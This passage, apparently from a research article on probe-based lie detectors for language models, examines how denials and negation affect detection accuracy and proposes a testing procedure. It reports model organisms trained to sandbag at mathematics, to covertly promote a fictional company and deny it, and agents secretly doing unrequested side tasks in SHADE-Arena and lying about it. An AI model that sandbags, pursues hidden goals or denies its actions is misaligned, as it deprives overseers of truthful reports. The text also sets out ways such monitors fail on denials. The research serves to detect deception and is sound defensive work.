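Performance also varied widely between the organisms. The AUROC was only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when answering questions about it. When they put an example of its behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but the example may also have made the lie easier to detect.

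The eighth organism provides a stricter control. It secretly promoted a fictional cloud company to users the system prompt marked as business customers, but behaved normally towards free users. It denied having this goal to both groups. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for business customers and 0.745 for free users, and only 2% of the denials to free users scored above the threshold. The two system prompts differed in a single line, so the probe was not just reacting to the wording of a denial.

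The experiment closest to "I did not delete the file" used SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent may secretly do something besides its assigned work. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied both a "Yes" and a "No" reply. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The lie was "No" for this question but "Yes" for "Did you respond truthfully?" The researchers used the two kinds of question in different experiments, so we can't tell whether one probe would give consistent results if both were asked about the same conversations.

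How much negation reduces lie detectors' accuracy is unknown, because none of these studies reports a detector's results separately for affirmative statements and denials. Long and colleagues separate the models' answers this way, but not the probes' results. The tests on hidden goals show how well a detector ranks denials, but include no affirmative lies about the same goals.

### How to test a lie detector on negation

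A research team could measure this with a fairly simple procedure.

1. **Include all four cells for every topic.** Agents are more likely to claim good deeds and deny bad ones, so natural lies include many like "I ran the tests" and "I did not delete the file". A detector could learn the topics instead of the lies. The test set therefore also needs honest and lying versions of "I deleted the file" and "I did not run the tests".
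2. **Check that each lie is a lie.** The team should confirm what the model believed and what it actually answered, because an instruction to lie may work less often on negated statements. Honest errors of both polarities belong in the test as well, since a lie detector should pass them.
3. **Score each polarity separately, then use one threshold for both.** In addition to an AUROC for each polarity, the team needs a shared threshold, which shows how many lies the detector would catch and how many false alarms it would raise in use. With 490 honest denials and a true false-alarm rate of 1%, chance alone could produce anywhere from 1 to 10 false alarms, so a precise estimate needs several thousand.
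4. **Repeat the test at every layer.** On the multiple-choice questions about hazards, logistic regression went from an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.31 between two layers of the same model. The team should choose a layer using reports of both polarities, and then measure performance on new ones.
5. **Vary the form of negation.** The set could include "not", "n't", "never", "failed to", "it is not the case that" and a bare "No". Leaving one form out of the training data shows whether the detector has learned more than a list of words. Prefixes such as "un-" need care, because they don't always reverse a claim's truth. For a detector that uses follow-up questions, the same probe should face both "Did you lie?" and "Were you honest?"
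6. **Use natural contexts.** "I did not delete the file" is an ordinary reply when a user has just asked where the file went. All four cells need the same kind of question before them, or the detector may learn the question instead.

If the detector works on affirmative reports, its results on denials can point to the cause of a failure.

| Result on denials | AUROC | At the shared threshold | What it indicates |
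|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | well below 0.5 | flags honest denials more often than lies | The detector tracks something that changes sign with polarity, such as the core claim. |
| Chance | about 0.5 | flags lies and honest denials equally often | The detector has no usable signal for denials at this layer, or two signals cancel out. |
| Shifted threshold | high | flags nearly all denials or almost none | The detector ranks denials correctly but adds or subtracts a fixed amount for polarity. |

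If a probe scores at chance on denials, the team can investigate by training a new probe on denials alone, at the same layer. If the new probe works on new topics, the activations contain the information and the first probe used the wrong direction. If the new probe also fails, the team should try other layers and more flexible probes. The team should also check each topic separately, because a probe that is right on some topics and inverted on others can average 0.5.

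A shifted threshold is the easiest fault to repair. The team can set one threshold for affirmations and another for denials, or use a score that compares two replies to the same conversation. Separate thresholds require the team to tell reliably which reports are denials, and this is difficult when one report contains several affirmations and denials.

Reversing an inverted detector's scores on denials has the same difficulty, and it may work for only some forms of negation. A detector that is insensitive to "not" could still handle "failed to" correctly, and reversing its scores on every denial would then make it wrong about "I failed to run the tests". Training on both affirmative and negated statements is safer, if the team tests the new detector on forms of negation absent from its training data.
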